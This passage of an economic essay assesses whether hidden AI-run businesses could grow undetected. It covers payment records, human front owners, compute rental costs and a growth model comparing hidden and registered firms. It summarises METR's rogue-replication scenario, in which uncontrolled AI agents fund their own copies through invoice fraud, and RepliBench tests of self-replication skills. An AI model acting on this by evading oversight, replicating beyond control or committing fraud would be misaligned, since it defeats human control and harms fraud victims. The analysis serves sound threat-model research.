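An AI-run business also gains less from hiding than a human-run one does. In Ulyssea's research on Brazil, much of the cost that informal firms avoid comes from employing people legally, such as payroll tax and labour rules. A business without employees doesn't have these costs, but it can still avoid tax on its profits and, if it sells to households, VAT. It can also avoid disclosing who owns it, which for some businesses could be worth more than the tax.

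### Payments and legal owners

An AI system can't take banknotes unless a person collects them for it, so nearly all its income is recorded in some company's database, and those records last. A tax inspector who arrives three years late will find no trace of the cash a hairdresser was paid for haircuts in her kitchen, but can still get three years of card receipts.

An enterprise using stablecoins could avoid banks, but its transfers would still be recorded on a blockchain. Value added of $1 billion a year is about $83 million a month, more than 50 times the $1.6 million of apparently genuine x402 payments that Artemis found in a month. Agents buying from other agents are far too small a market, so the enterprise would have to sell to ordinary customers, most of whom pay by card or bank transfer. Total stablecoin transfers are far larger than those made through x402, so $83 million a month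 wouldn't necessarily attract attention among them. The enterprise would still have to convert its stablecoins into something its suppliers accept.

An unrecorded AI-run business eventually needs a person to own its bank account, sign its contract for computing and answer letters from the tax office. This person has unusual power over the business, because if the account's legal owner empties it, an AI system operating on its own behalf can't sue to recover the money. A human who secretly owns the business doesn't have this problem, which is one reason to expect the first hidden AI-run businesses to have human owners.

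Using people as owners also brings back the risk that someone talks, which having no employees had removed. If each of the 100 units has one legal owner who knows what it is, and each owner has a 1 percent chance per year of talking, the chance that all of them stay silent for a year is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Over five years it is less than 1 percent. Owners who know only about their own unit can reveal less. Each unit that registers a company to get an account also creates an official record, and a unit that reports its income is no longer unrecorded.

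### METR's scenario

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, described a much more ambitious hidden enterprise in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). In this scenario, AI agents that nobody controls repeatedly earn money and spend it on computing to run more copies of themselves. No human owner takes the profits, so all of the money can go into growth.

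METR's example of a revenue source was business email compromise, a fraud in which someone poses as a supplier or an executive to get a company to pay the wrong account. METR estimated that AI agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they took 5 percent of that market. It considered the obvious obstacles, including the difficulty of buying processors without legal status and the authorities' efforts to shut the agents down, and found none decisive.

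At $2 per processor-hour, $300 million a year would rent about 17,000 processors, which would be a substantial operation. But the 5 percent is an assumption about what agents might take, and no agent has been shown to earn close to that much. The agents would have to compete with human fraudsters, who can also use AI systems, and get past banks trying to stop both.

Fraud is also more likely to be reported than shadow economic activity. When a builder works for cash, he and his customer both gain and neither has a reason to report it, whereas a company that loses $200,000 to a false invoice has a strong reason to call its bank and the police. Complaints therefore grow roughly in proportion to the income from fraud. Fraud also adds nothing to GDP, because it has no willing buyer and so isn't production. The agents in METR's example could earn $300 million without belonging to the shadow economy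 under any of the statisticians' definitions, and we can learn very little about them from decades of research on plumbers and restaurants that hide their income.

The UK's AI Security Institute later tested some of the skills such agents would need in *RepliBench* (2025). The best models could do many of the separate tasks, such as starting copies on rented computers, but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. This supports METR's view that the basic technical steps are feasible, but suggests that identity checks were a more serious obstacle at the time. The test used models from early 2025, and current ones are much more capable, so it is better evidence of which steps are hard than of whether today's models would fail at them.

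### What a billion dollars would rent

Renting a processor for a full year, or 8,760 hours, costs $17,520 at $2 an hour, so $1 billion rents about 57,000 of them for that long. The $2 is a round figure for Nvidia's H100, an older chip that is still a common yardstick, and prices have risen. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, published on the website of Akash, which itself rents out processors, cites a median of about $3.39 for on-demand rental. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, since updated) gives $5.97 for capacity that Amazon's cloud customers pay for in advance.

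| Price per hour | Terms | Processors that $1 billion rents for a year |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | Round figure | 57,000 |
| $2.35 | One-year contract, March 2026 | 48,600 |
| $3.39 | On demand, median | 33,700 |
| $5.97 | Amazon, prepaid | 19,100 |

IntuitionLabs also lists offers from $1.49 an hour. But the lowest 2026 price in the table requires a one-year commitment, and a supplier that reserves thousands of processors for someone will want to know who is paying. The same money rents about 30 percent fewer processors on demand, if any are available. SemiAnalysis found on-demand capacity sold out for every type of processor in early 2026, with existing customers unwilling to give theirs up. A shortage like this is an obstacle for an unknown buyer, but it could ease within a year or two if suppliers build enough capacity.

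The AI company xAI opened its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 2024 with about 100,000 H100s. At the contract price, $1 billion would rent about half as many, or 48,600. Newer data centres are larger, so the enterprise wouldn't need one of the largest sites in the world to itself, but it would still be a very large customer. With cooling, an H100 uses roughly as much electricity as an average American home, so 48,600 of them would use as much as a fair-sized town.

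The $10 million and $100 billion enterprises are easier to judge. At $2.35 an hour, $10 million rents about 490 processors for a year, as many as plenty of start-ups rent. The supplier would know the account but have little reason to wonder about it. $100 billion would rent 4.9 million processors, almost 50 times as many as the original Colossus had. Only a handful of companies could supply even a fraction of that, and the order would change the market price. I think the supplier's executives would know a computing-dependent business by name at well below $1 billion a year.

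These figures are for an enterprise that spends the full amount on computing. A business with value added of $1 billion has already paid for the computing it uses in production, and the table shows how much more it could rent if it kept all its profit. A business that needs little computing, such as one that resells goods, could grow larger before any computing supplier noticed. It would instead depend on other suppliers and on somebody to ship the goods.

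### The case for registering

One interpretation is that friction would keep hidden AI-run enterprises small. Another is that hiding matters little, because an AI system could grow faster through a registered company that pays its taxes. We can use a simple growth model to compare the growth of hidden and registered companies.

Suppose an AI-run business starts with $10 million, with a target of $1 billion. In each round, it gets back $1.20 for every $1.00 it spends and reinvests all of it. A hidden business pays no tax but loses some of its money each round to frozen accounts, cancelled contracts and dishonest partners. A registered business pays the 21 percent US federal tax on its 20 cents of profit, which leaves $1.158 for each dollar spent.

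| Business | Multiplies its money each round by | Rounds from $10 million to $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden, no losses | 1.200 | 25 |
| Registered, pays 21% tax on profit | 1.158 | 31 |
| Hidden, loses 10% each round | 1.080 | 60 |
| Hidden, loses 17% each round | 0.996 | Never |

Tax takes part of the profit, while a frozen account takes the capital as well. In this example, hiding therefore pays only if the business loses less than 3.5 percent of its money per round. The limit is higher for a more profitable business, reaching 10.5 percent for one that gets back $2.00 for every dollar. The model leaves out credit, which further favours the registered company because it can borrow or sell shares instead of waiting for its profits to accumulate. It can also sign a one-year contract for computing and sue a customer who doesn't pay.

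The numbers are invented, and the most important one, the rate at which a hidden AI-run business would lose money, is unknown. Some evidence suggests that friction would stop such a business from growing. Every wholly unregistered firm researchers have measured is small, hiding gets harder with digital payments, and AI systems still struggle to run a shop at a profit. But the evidence on firm size comes from businesses with poor managers and talkative employees, and a capable AI system would have neither. Friction would probably stop a $1 billion enterprise that depends on rented computing, because it would have too few possible suppliers. I see much less reason to think it would stop a $10 million one.

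The argument for registering is stronger, but it applies only to businesses that can register. A company needs people to act as directors and answer for it, and a product it can legally sell. AI agents that had escaped their developers would have no such people, and a fraud has no legal product, so METR's agents couldn't simply register to grow faster. A person who owns an AI-run business with a legal product and wants it to grow large would usually do better to register it than to hide it entirely. If dishonest, that owner could still understate the profit, as owners of human-run businesses do.

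A registered company may also attract less attention than a hidden one. Its bank has identified its directors, its suppliers have a contract and the tax office has a return, so none of them has a reason to ask who or what makes the company's decisions.
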